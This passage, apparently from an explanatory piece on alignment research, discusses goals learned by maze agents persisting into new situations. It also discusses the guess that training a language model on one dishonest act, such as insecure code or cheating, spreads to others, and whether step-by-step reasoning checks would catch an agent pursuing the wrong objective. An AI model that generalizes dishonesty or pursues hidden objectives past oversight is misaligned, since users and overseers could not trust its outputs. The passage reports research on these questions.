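In language models, as in the mazes, a correct reward may not determine how the agent behaves in new situations, and what it learned earlier can influence that behaviour. Early goals persisted in the mazes. Similarly, the patterns that Barzdukas and colleagues created by supervised training survived reinforcement learning, which only changed how often the model used them.

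Brown and Young hope their work will help predict how several stages of training shape the most advanced AI systems, but applying their model to language models is still conjecture. They could describe every object in a maze by its colour and shape, but no one has a comparable list of features for everything a language model might pursue. One guess is that language models respond to "dishonest" as the maze agents did to "red", so that training on one dishonest act makes others more likely. The results on insecure code and cheating fit this guess, but they do not test the formula or its predictions about the order of training.

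There is also little evidence about long tasks. Some developers reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, which helps catch errors in mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cautions that this evidence does not show that such checks would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over many steps that might each look reasonable. None of these experiments includes a language model that chooses its tokens by learned action values, so they do not show whether such a model would acquire different tendencies.
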